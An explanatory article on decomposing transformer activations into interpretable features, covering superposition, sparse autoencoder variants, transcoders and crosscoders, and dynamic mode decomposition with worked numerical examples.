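# Decomposing neural network activations into interpretable features: dynamical and static methods

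## Activations, features and the two families of methods

A neural network turns its input into its output through long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number usually can't be interpreted on its own. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, uses two families of methods to break these lists into parts that a person can understand. Static methods write one list at a time as a sum of parts. The main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds the list from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Dynamical methods take a series of lists, fit a rule for how each turns into the next, and split that rule into patterns that grow, fade or oscillate. The main example is dynamic mode decomposition, which comes from fluid mechanics.

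### A sentence inside a transformer

To process text with a transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and each layer outputs one vector per token. An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-3B, a fairly small language model with 36 layers and $d$ = 2,048. If each word in "The river bank flooded" is one token, this model has 4 × 37 = 148 activations for the sentence, counting the starting vectors, or about 303,000 numbers. Each number is identified by its token, layer and dimension.

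A transformer layer does not overwrite the vector that reaches it. Each layer has two components, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

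where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. So the activation after layer $\ell$ equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added up to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. The two components differ in what they can draw on. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, attention at one position uses that position and the earlier ones, while the MLP uses the current position only. The vector at "bank" therefore starts out with no trace of "river", can pick it up through attention, and never receives anything from "flooded".

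An older kind of network, the recurrent network, reads one token at a time and carries forward a single vector called the *hidden state*. It computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the new token, with the same weights at every step. Barez and colleagues trace attempts to decompose such vectors back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis (defined below) to the hidden states of a small recurrent network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

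### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious way to split an activation is by its coordinates, but in the residual stream there is little reason to expect this to work. Anyone could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and end up with a network that behaves identically, so no coordinate should be special. (In practice some are. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame the Adam optimizer, the training algorithm, because it rescales its updates one dimension at a time.)

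Individual coordinates are better candidates for features inside the MLP, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. This sets the axes apart from other directions, and researchers call these coordinates neurons. An easily interpreted neuron would fire on the word "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, but many neurons are not this selective. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a *polysemantic* neuron as one that fires in response to many unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons responding to a single feature seem rare in large language models.

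Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to *features*. The literature commonly uses the term loosely, to mean a part of an activation, usually a direction with a strength, that a method picks out as a candidate unit of meaning. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as something that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal effect on how the network expresses it. Much of the disagreement over particular methods is about whether their output meets this stricter definition.

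The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal along the direction of every feature it overlaps with. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active together and interference stays low.

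Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained on synthetic data, where five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They add that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

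An even smaller example shows why sparsity helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts two features on a single line. Feature A contributes +1, feature B contributes −1, and each is on independently with probability $p$. Reading a positive value as A and a negative value as B fails only when both features are on and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in 400 at $p$ = 0.05. But this rule is nonlinear because it cuts off at zero, and no linear rule does nearly as well on the same line, however rare the features are.

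Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and there are as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues list this kind of rotation, redundancy from training noise, and a shortage of dimensions as rival explanations for polysemantic neurons, and note that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also points out that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Superposition is best treated as a working assumption that has good support in toy models and underlies most static methods.

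### Two questions about the same table

With a static method, a researcher picks one activation and asks which parts make up this vector. The answer has the form

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $w_i$ is a direction that the method has learned, and $f_i$ says how much of it this activation contains. For "bank" the parts might include one for landforms and one for nouns. With a dynamical method, the researcher lines up a series of activations $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ and asks which parts of the sequence persist, fade or oscillate. The simplest version fits a single matrix $A$ such that $x_{k+1} \approx A x_k$ and then takes $A$ apart. Shuffling the activations makes the difference plain: a static method would in principle return the same parts, because it never looks at order, whereas the matrix $A$ would lose its meaning.

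Everything in a dynamical study depends on what counts as a step. The literature uses at least four *step axes*:

- Token position. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, stay at one layer and follow the MLP's outputs from token to token.
- Layer depth. Kayal and Dashti follow the residual stream from one layer to the next, and *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) does the same in networks that process images.
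- Recurrent step, as in Elman's network, where hidden states come in a natural order.
- Generation step. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at activations as a time series while the model produces text, and remarks that systematic work of this kind is rare.

The word "dynamical" in a title doesn't specify what a study treats as time, and very often it is layers rather than tokens. This changes what a result means. Decay across tokens means that information fades as the text goes on, while decay across layers means that later layers shrink a direction, perhaps within a single word.

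The fitted matrix also has different limitations along each axis. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, although a new token arrives each time. Along token positions in a transformer, a new token also arrives at each step, and the next activation depends on all the earlier tokens through attention, so a rule that uses only the previous activation necessarily omits some of that information. Between layers no new input arrives, but each layer has its own weights, and one matrix for the whole stack has to average over them.

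### The linear algebra

*Projection* measures how much of an activation $x$ lies along a direction $v$. It is the dot product of $x$ and $v$ divided by the length of $v$. Projection isolates a single feature only when that feature's direction is perpendicular to the others. In the pentagon above, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one unit of a feature adds 0.31 to the projection onto each neighbouring direction.

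An *eigenvector* of a square matrix $A$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so $Av = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the *eigenvalue*. If $A$ is a step rule, then $k$ steps multiply $v$ by $\lambda^k$. After ten steps, $v$ shrinks to about 35% of its original length if $\lambda = 0.9$ and grows to about 2.6 times that length if $\lambda = 1.1$. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs when the matrix is real. The magnitude of such a pair gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle gives the rotation per step, so an angle of 36 degrees means an oscillation that repeats every ten steps. The eigenvectors of $A$ need not be perpendicular to one another.

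The *singular value decomposition* factors any matrix, square or not, as $X = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are mutually perpendicular directions, as are the columns of $V$, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which are non-negative, in descending order. If the columns of $X$ are activations with their mean subtracted, the columns of $U$ are the *principal components*. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps the leading few. It is a static method, fast and free of random choices, but it returns at most $d$ directions, all perpendicular to each other, so it cannot list a layer's features if the superposition hypothesis is right.

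*Variance explained* is the share of the variation in a set of activations that a decomposition reproduces. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, a method that always guesses the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The same formula works for a single feature's strength. In the example of two features on one line, with $p$ = 0.05, the nonlinear rule explains about 95% of each feature's variance, and the best linear rule explains exactly 50%.

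A high score should be compared with the score from simply copying the current layer's activation as the prediction for the next. Layers add to the residual stream, so activations in adjacent layers tend to be similar. On prompts from five exam subjects, Kayal and Dashti found that copying gave an average relative error of 0.245 and their fitted matrix 0.190. The matrix reduces the error by about 22%, but most of its accuracy comes from the similarity between layers. They also compute variance explained from this relative error, which measures error relative to the activation's size rather than its spread around a mean, so their scores are not directly comparable with the $R^2$ above.

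### Four claims a decomposition can make

A researcher presenting a decomposition may claim that its parts reconstruct the activation, that they match human concepts, that the network uses them, or that repeating the procedure would find them again. These claims need different evidence. Shi and colleagues use a finer, six-level scale and stress that a positive result at one level does not settle the others.

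Rebuilding is the easiest to test, usually by measuring the variance explained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token on average. A stricter test puts the rebuilt activation back into the network and checks whether the output stays the same. Passing either test is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because any full set of $d$ perpendicular axes, such as the principal components, rebuilds every activation perfectly.

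To show that a feature matches a concept, a researcher has to show that the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. They measured it by having another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages fitted a feature's description. A coherent pattern among the passages that activate a feature most strongly is much weaker evidence than it seems, because Bolukbasi and others (cited by Shi and colleagues) found such patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

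We can test whether a method finds the same parts again by rerunning it from a different random start, on different data, or with a larger dictionary (the learned set of directions). PCA does well on the narrowest version of this test because it always finds the same components in the same data, but this consistency comes from the algorithm and would hold even for activations that no later layer uses.

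Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention. The researcher removes the feature from the activation (ablation) or amplifies it, then measures the change in the output. Explaining the network's behaviour requires this evidence, because a direction can help reconstruct the activation, match a concept and appear in every run, yet still be a by-product whose removal would not change the network's answer. Even a successful intervention has limits. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but that other structures may also drive refusal. Templeton and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by altering its features, but concede that they lack rigorous methods to tell whether those features faithfully capture the model's computation.

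## Dictionary methods: one activation as a sum of few directions

Sparse autoencoders descend from *sparse coding*, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in papers of 1996 and 1997 on how the visual system represents images. It writes a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx Dz,$$

where each column of $D$ is one direction from the dictionary and $z$ lists how much of each direction to add. Most entries of $z$ are zero. The dictionary is usually *overcomplete*, meaning that it has more directions than $x$ has dimensions. PCA cannot offer this, and a layer in superposition requires it.

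Fitting the model means choosing $D$, and a code $z$ for every activation, so as to make

$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

as small as possible on average, with every column of $D$ held at length 1. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the *L1 penalty*, the summed size of the entries, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers would rather penalise the number of nonzero entries, called *L0*, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The dictionary and the codes also depend on each other during fitting: a poor dictionary leads to poor codes, which lead to poor updates of the dictionary.

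Two other classical decompositions are less suitable. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose strengths vary independently, but Shi and colleagues note that the conventional version returns at most as many components as there are dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires the data, directions and strengths to be zero or above. That works for pixel brightness, but residual-stream activations contain negative numbers. Sparse autoencoders require only the strengths to be zero or above, so their directions can point anywhere.

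### Three directions in a plane

With an overcomplete dictionary, different codes can reconstruct the same activation exactly. For example, three unit vectors $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, sum to zero, so adding the same amount $c$ of all three changes nothing. The activation $d_1 + d_2$ therefore has infinitely many exact codes, $(1+c,\ 1+c,\ c)$. If strengths cannot be negative, then $c \ge 0$ and the L1 penalty is $\lambda(2 + 3c)$, so minimizing the penalty gives $c = 0$ and the code $(1, 1, 0)$.

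The ban on negative strengths matters here as much as the penalty does. Without it, $c = -1$ gives the code $(0, 0, -1)$, which has a penalty of $\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$ and would win. One reading has two features present and the other has a single feature running backwards, and no measurement of this one activation could tell them apart. (Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which the sparse answer is also the true one.)

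### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Classical sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead a network trained to produce the code in a single pass, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. The language model stays unchanged.

1. Software runs the language model on a large body of text and records its activations at one place. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and multiplied every activation by one constant so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions.
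2. The *encoder* multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned bias and sets negative results to zero: $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. Many papers call these entries *latents*, to avoid assuming that they match anything in the network.
3. The *decoder* adds up the directions in those amounts: $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary.
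4. The loss is $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|w_i\|$, where $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$.
5. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

Without the factor $\|w_i\|$ in the loss, training could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. Some SAEs instead prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

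The single pass loses some accuracy, as the three directions show. The strength of $d_1$ should be 1 for the activations $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$. Before the ReLU, an encoder output is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. These three activations do not lie on one line, so if such a sum equals 1 at all three, it equals 1 over the whole plane, including at $d_2$, where the strength should be 0. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for noisy data in which each feature is either on or off. They show that if a feature's direction overlaps with another, no single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is on, whatever function is applied to the sum.

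Shi and colleagues trace one defence of the simple encoder to a 2023 report. The network's own layers read features with similarly simple operations, so a code that only an iterative solver could find might contain information that the network cannot use. This argument is plausible, but the report did not test it.

### Shrinkage, dead features and the sparsity budget

The L1 penalty grows with the size of each strength, so training can lower the loss by making the strengths a little too small. This side effect is called *shrinkage*. The activation $d_1 + d_2$ has strengths $(1, 1, 0)$, but the full loss is lowest at $(1-\lambda,\ 1-\lambda,\ 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first two strengths are 0.8.

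The ReLU makes this worse. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe a feature whose encoder output is high when the feature is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. Suppose these outputs are 1 and 0.3. The ReLU keeps the 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes it, but also reduces the output for a real occurrence from 1 to 0.7.

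Later designs therefore separate detecting whether a feature is on from estimating its strength. *Gated* SAEs compute the two along separate paths and penalise only the first. Shi and colleagues report that gated SAEs need about half as many active features for the same accuracy at many sites in a network. Human raters who did not know which design they were judging found the features about as interpretable as those of earlier SAEs.

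In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the sparsity penalty. Their *TopK* SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero, and its main loss is the squared error. This removes the cause of shrinkage. It also lets researchers set L0 directly by choosing $k$, instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

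They also worked on *dead features*, dictionary entries that stop activating during training. A dead feature wastes computation and rarely recovers, because it receives almost no gradient. A feature is usually counted as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that by this criterion about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures and reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million with two changes. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature starts out responding to its own direction, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the error left over by the live ones.

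The drawback of a fixed $k$ is that simple activations get as many features as complicated ones. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest encoder outputs across a batch of $n$ activations, so $k$ is only the average number of features per activation. Some activations then used a single feature and others more than 80. Many of the sparsest came from the marker that opens every text, where there is little to represent. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a feature's presence on one token doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, two small open models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same average sparsity.

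Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the *JumpReLU* design, which instead gives each feature its own learned threshold. Outputs below the threshold become zero and outputs above it pass through unchanged, so in the example above a threshold slightly over 0.3 removes the false positive and leaves the real strength at 1. The loss penalises L0 itself. For any one activation, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the loss, so the ordinary gradient for the threshold is zero. Training substitutes a gradient based on outputs close to the threshold, and the same paper proves that this estimates how the *average* loss would change.

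In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but it no longer beat JumpReLU at preserving the model's predictions once more than 16 features were active on average. JumpReLU also brings back the search for a suitable $\lambda$. Better thresholds may not make features easier to understand, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues found randomly chosen JumpReLU, TopK and Gated features similarly interpretable.

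### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries have a different problem, *feature splitting*, in which one feature from a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that marks tokens beginning with the letter L and found two, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. They don't consider this split necessarily harmful, since both features are easy to recognise.

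*Feature absorption* is a more worrying problem, in which a general feature appears to track a concept but fails to activate on some instances, and a more specific feature that includes the concept's direction activates instead. In an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction, which they had found separately by training a classifier. Ablating the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

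Training for sparsity is enough to cause absorption. Every occurrence of "short" also begins with S, so representing the two facts separately takes two active features. An SAE can instead merge both directions into the "short" feature and switch off the "begins with S" feature for that word, which reconstructs the activation equally well with one active feature. If the two original directions are perpendicular and of length 1, merging also lowers the L1 penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four known directions in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged them in this way. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all. A feature used to detect, say, biased or deceptive behaviour can therefore miss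 cases, and its top examples would not reveal this.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, *composition*, in which an SAE learns "red triangle" as one feature although colour and shape vary independently. The paper's *Matryoshka* SAE is meant to counter all three faults. It arranges a dictionary of 65,536 features into five nested sets, from the first 2,048 features to the first 6,144 and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the squared errors from rebuilding the activation with each set alone. If a "starts with S" feature is in the smallest set, a later feature for "short" can't replace it on that word, because the smallest set has to rebuild the activation without the later feature.

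With 40 active features on average, nesting reduced the absorption rate on first-letter tests from 0.49 for BatchTopK to 0.05, and the average number of features per letter from three to one. Variance explained dropped from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. The improvement is large relative to these drawbacks, but first letters are a narrow test, and Shi and colleagues point out that the researcher imposes the hierarchy rather than discovering it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee that another training run will find the same useful features.

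### Changing what the dictionary predicts

All of the designs above reconstruct their input activation. Squared error gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a standard SAE that devoted 593 features to the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although changing activations along that direction at positions after the first token barely affected the model's output. An *end-to-end* SAE, which trains on the model's final output and on activations in later layers, devoted two features to the same neighbourhood.

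A *transcoder* goes further and models a computation. It reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again through a sparse code. Each feature then has an encoder direction $u$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction $w$, which it adds to the residual stream. Because contributions to the residual stream simply add up, feature $i$ in one layer contributes directly to the input of an active feature $j$ in a later layer by the amount

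$$z_i\,(w_i \cdot u_j).$$

The strength $z_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all texts. With an SAE at the same place, the path from one feature to the next runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the connection changes with the input. However, the formula describes the transcoder, and it applies to the network only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. It also treats the attention pattern as given.

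Researchers disagree about whether this convenience reduces accuracy. Shi and colleagues report that the inventors of transcoders found them as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 Small and two other models, whereas Google DeepMind found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups mention uneven tuning as a possible reason. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a separate concern that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", in which case the dictionary partly duplicates coordinates that the MLP already had.

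If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists along the residual stream appears in each one. A *crosscoder* represents the feature once, with a single strength and one direction per layer. The basic version reads from and writes to all the layers it covers, while causal versions read at one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, the basic version reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. *Cross-layer transcoders* combine crosscoders with transcoders. They read the input to one MLP and help to predict the outputs of all the MLPs downstream (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Crosscoders are static methods in the sense used here, because they describe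 several layers jointly without fitting a rule that leads from one layer to the next.

### From a one-layer model to public collections

The first SAE results on language models came in 2023, when Anthropic researchers extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published similar work. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether the method would scale to commercial models. Their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, published in May 2024, showed that it could, at least as a matter of engineering. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By that measure,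 even a very large dictionary left out a good deal of what the model uses.

The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues quote the release's warning that a dictionary of 30 million entries would not show that a model has 30 million features, since many entries probably overlap.

In 2026 a researcher can often download a dictionary instead of training one. Gemma Scope 2, used in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), includes SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and presents them as tools for model development as well as interpretation. Public transcoders also exist for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and those for Qwen 3 have 163,840 features each. Cross-layer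 transcoders are available for two smaller models.

No single design has become standard. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last using BatchTopK selection), with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, much smaller than the largest of 2024. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies the idea of a shared limit on active features to transcoders and divides that limit among layers. Vafaii and colleagues have returned to iterative inference with BeFOND, which has no encoder. It updates its feature estimates repeatedly, and evidence for one feature lowers the estimates for features that overlap with it. On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with about 524,000 features matched Gemma Scope's SAEs at detecting concepts from a single feature, after training on roughly 6 million tokens where the SAEs used 8 billion. That is far less training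 data, but the result comes from one group, and earlier attempts at iterative inference on language models gave mixed results.

### Shared assumptions

All these dictionaries represent a feature as a direction with a strength. If a network stored the days of the week as points around a circle, a dictionary would have to split that single object among several directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies such curved structures using SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

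The methods also assume that explanations with fewer active parts are better. Absorption is one way this assumption can fail, and Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each, by having a direction for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure.

The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary and, through $k$ or $\lambda$, the average number of active features. BatchTopK lets the number vary between activations, but the researcher still sets the average, so it is not a finding about the network. The average also affects what the features mean. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features that missed many instances, while those with many active features had first-letter features that also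 fired on the wrong tokens. Even with the same settings, training from a different random initialization can produce partly different features.

Finally, the loss scores each activation separately. For the SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), each training update draws 8,192 token positions at random from a store of about 262,000 activations, so neighbouring words are rarely side by side, and the loss would be the same if they were. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the BatchTopK objective amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are drawn independently from one distribution, although in a real sentence each activation depends on the words before it.

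## Dynamical methods: a sequence of activations as a sum of modes

Dynamical methods use the order of the activations, which dictionary methods ignore. The simplest is dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which Peter Schmid published in 2010 as a way of finding patterns in fluid flows. It needs a recorded sequence of states but no knowledge of the equations behind them, and it approximates the state after $k$ steps as

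$$x_k \approx \sum_j b_j\,\lambda_j^k\,\varphi_j.$$

Each mode $\varphi_j$ is a fixed direction, $b_j$ is its strength at the start, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ multiplies that strength at every step. The starting strengths and eigenvalues therefore determine all the later strengths, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes new strengths for every activation. This makes DMD's claim about the data much stronger and easier to refute. Basic DMD returns at most as many modes as the activations have dimensions, so, like PCA, it cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition.

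### The algorithm

DMD fits a matrix $A$ by minimizing the summed squared error of $x_{k+1} \approx Ax_k$. *Tensor-based dynamic mode decomposition* (2016) describes the standard procedure. The numbers below are from Kayal and Dashti, who applied DMD to the layers of Qwen2.5-3B separately for each exam subject.

1. Put the states side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and put the successor of each state in the same column of a second matrix $Y$. Pairs from different texts can share the two matrices. With 100 prompts and 36 layer-to-layer transitions per prompt, each matrix has 3,600 columns.
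2. Compute the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ and keep the $r$ largest singular values with their columns of $U$ and $V$. Kayal and Dashti kept 100.
3. Form $\tilde A = U^\top Y V \Sigma^{-1}$, the best-fitting step rule within the space that the kept columns of $U$ span. It has 10,000 entries here, whereas the full $A$ would have 4.2 million.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda$ and eigenvectors $w$ of $\tilde A$.
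5. Turn each eigenvector back into a direction in activation space, $\varphi = Uw$. This is the mode.
6. Rank the modes and keep the leading ones.

Kayal and Dashti used exact DMD, a variant from *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) that changes step 5 to $\varphi = \lambda^{-1} Y V \Sigma^{-1} w$. According to *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016), the two versions give the same modes if the columns of $Y$ lie in the span of the columns of $X$. Otherwise, the standard modes miss any direction that occurs only in $Y$.

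Step 6 has no agreed rule. Joshi and colleagues tried ranking modes by their initial strength and by their average strength over the sequence. A mode that starts strong but decays quickly ranks much higher by initial strength than by average strength. Kayal and Dashti multiplied the length of each mode by the overall size of its strengths across all recorded states.

If a sequence has fewer transitions than its states have dimensions, and the states are linearly independent, some matrix fits every transition perfectly, whatever process produced the states. A 50-token text in a model with 2,048 dimensions has far fewer transitions than dimensions. A good fit to such a text is therefore evidence of linear dynamics only if the same matrix also predicts data it was not fitted to.

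### A worked example with two modes

Suppose the true rule is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the state starts at (2, 1). The next state is (1.4, 0.5) and the one after that is (1.06, 0.25). DMD receives only these three states, arranged as

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.4 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.06 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

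Since $X$ is invertible, the fit is $YX^{-1}$, which equals $A$ exactly. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The starting state is one unit of each, so the whole sequence is

$$x_k = 0.9^k\,(1, 0) + 0.5^k\,(1, 1).$$

If we apply PCA to the three states without subtracting their mean, its top direction lies at about 23 degrees to the horizontal axis, between the modes at 0 and 45 degrees. This direction accounts for 99.3% of the states' summed squared length, so it summarizes their positions very well, but no part of the sequence evolves independently along it. Reversing the order of the states would leave the PCA result unchanged, but DMD would then return the same two modes with eigenvalues of 1.11 and 2, so both would grow.

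The example also shows how truncation in step 2 can go wrong. The largest singular value of $X$ accounts for 99.7% of its squared size, so a researcher might reasonably keep only that one. DMD then returns a single mode at 24 degrees with an eigenvalue of 0.68 and recovers neither true mode. Truncation removes noise, but because it selects directions by size, it can also remove a small direction that is essential to the dynamics.

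Because the modes are not perpendicular, projecting a state onto each mode gives the wrong strengths. If the modes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, the state (2, 1) contains one unit of each, but its projection onto (1, 0) is 2. Kayal and Dashti find the correct strengths by solving for all the modes together. Joshi and colleagues' DMDIntel method, which scores tokens by their influence on a classification, uses projections onto individual modes, so a change along one mode also changes the measured strength of every mode that overlaps with it.

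### Half-lives and periods

If $|\lambda| < 1$, the strength of a mode halves every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda|}$$

steps. In the example, the half-life is 6.6 steps for the eigenvalue 0.9 and one step for 0.5. Half-lives become very sensitive to error as eigenvalues approach 1. An eigenvalue of 0.98 gives 34 steps and one of 0.99 gives 69, so an error of 1% in the eigenvalue doubles the apparent memory.

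The period of an oscillation, in steps, is 360 degrees divided by the eigenvalue's angle. A negative real eigenvalue has an angle of 180 degrees, so its mode changes sign at every step. This is the fastest oscillation that DMD can represent.

A half-life applies to the strength of one mode, and the state as a whole can grow even while every mode shrinks. Changing the −0.4 in the example to −4 leaves both eigenvalues the same but brings the modes to within six degrees of each other. The state (0, 1) then moves to (−4, 0.5) in one step, which makes it about four times as long. It grows because the two modes nearly cancel at the start, then shrink at different rates and no longer cancel as closely.

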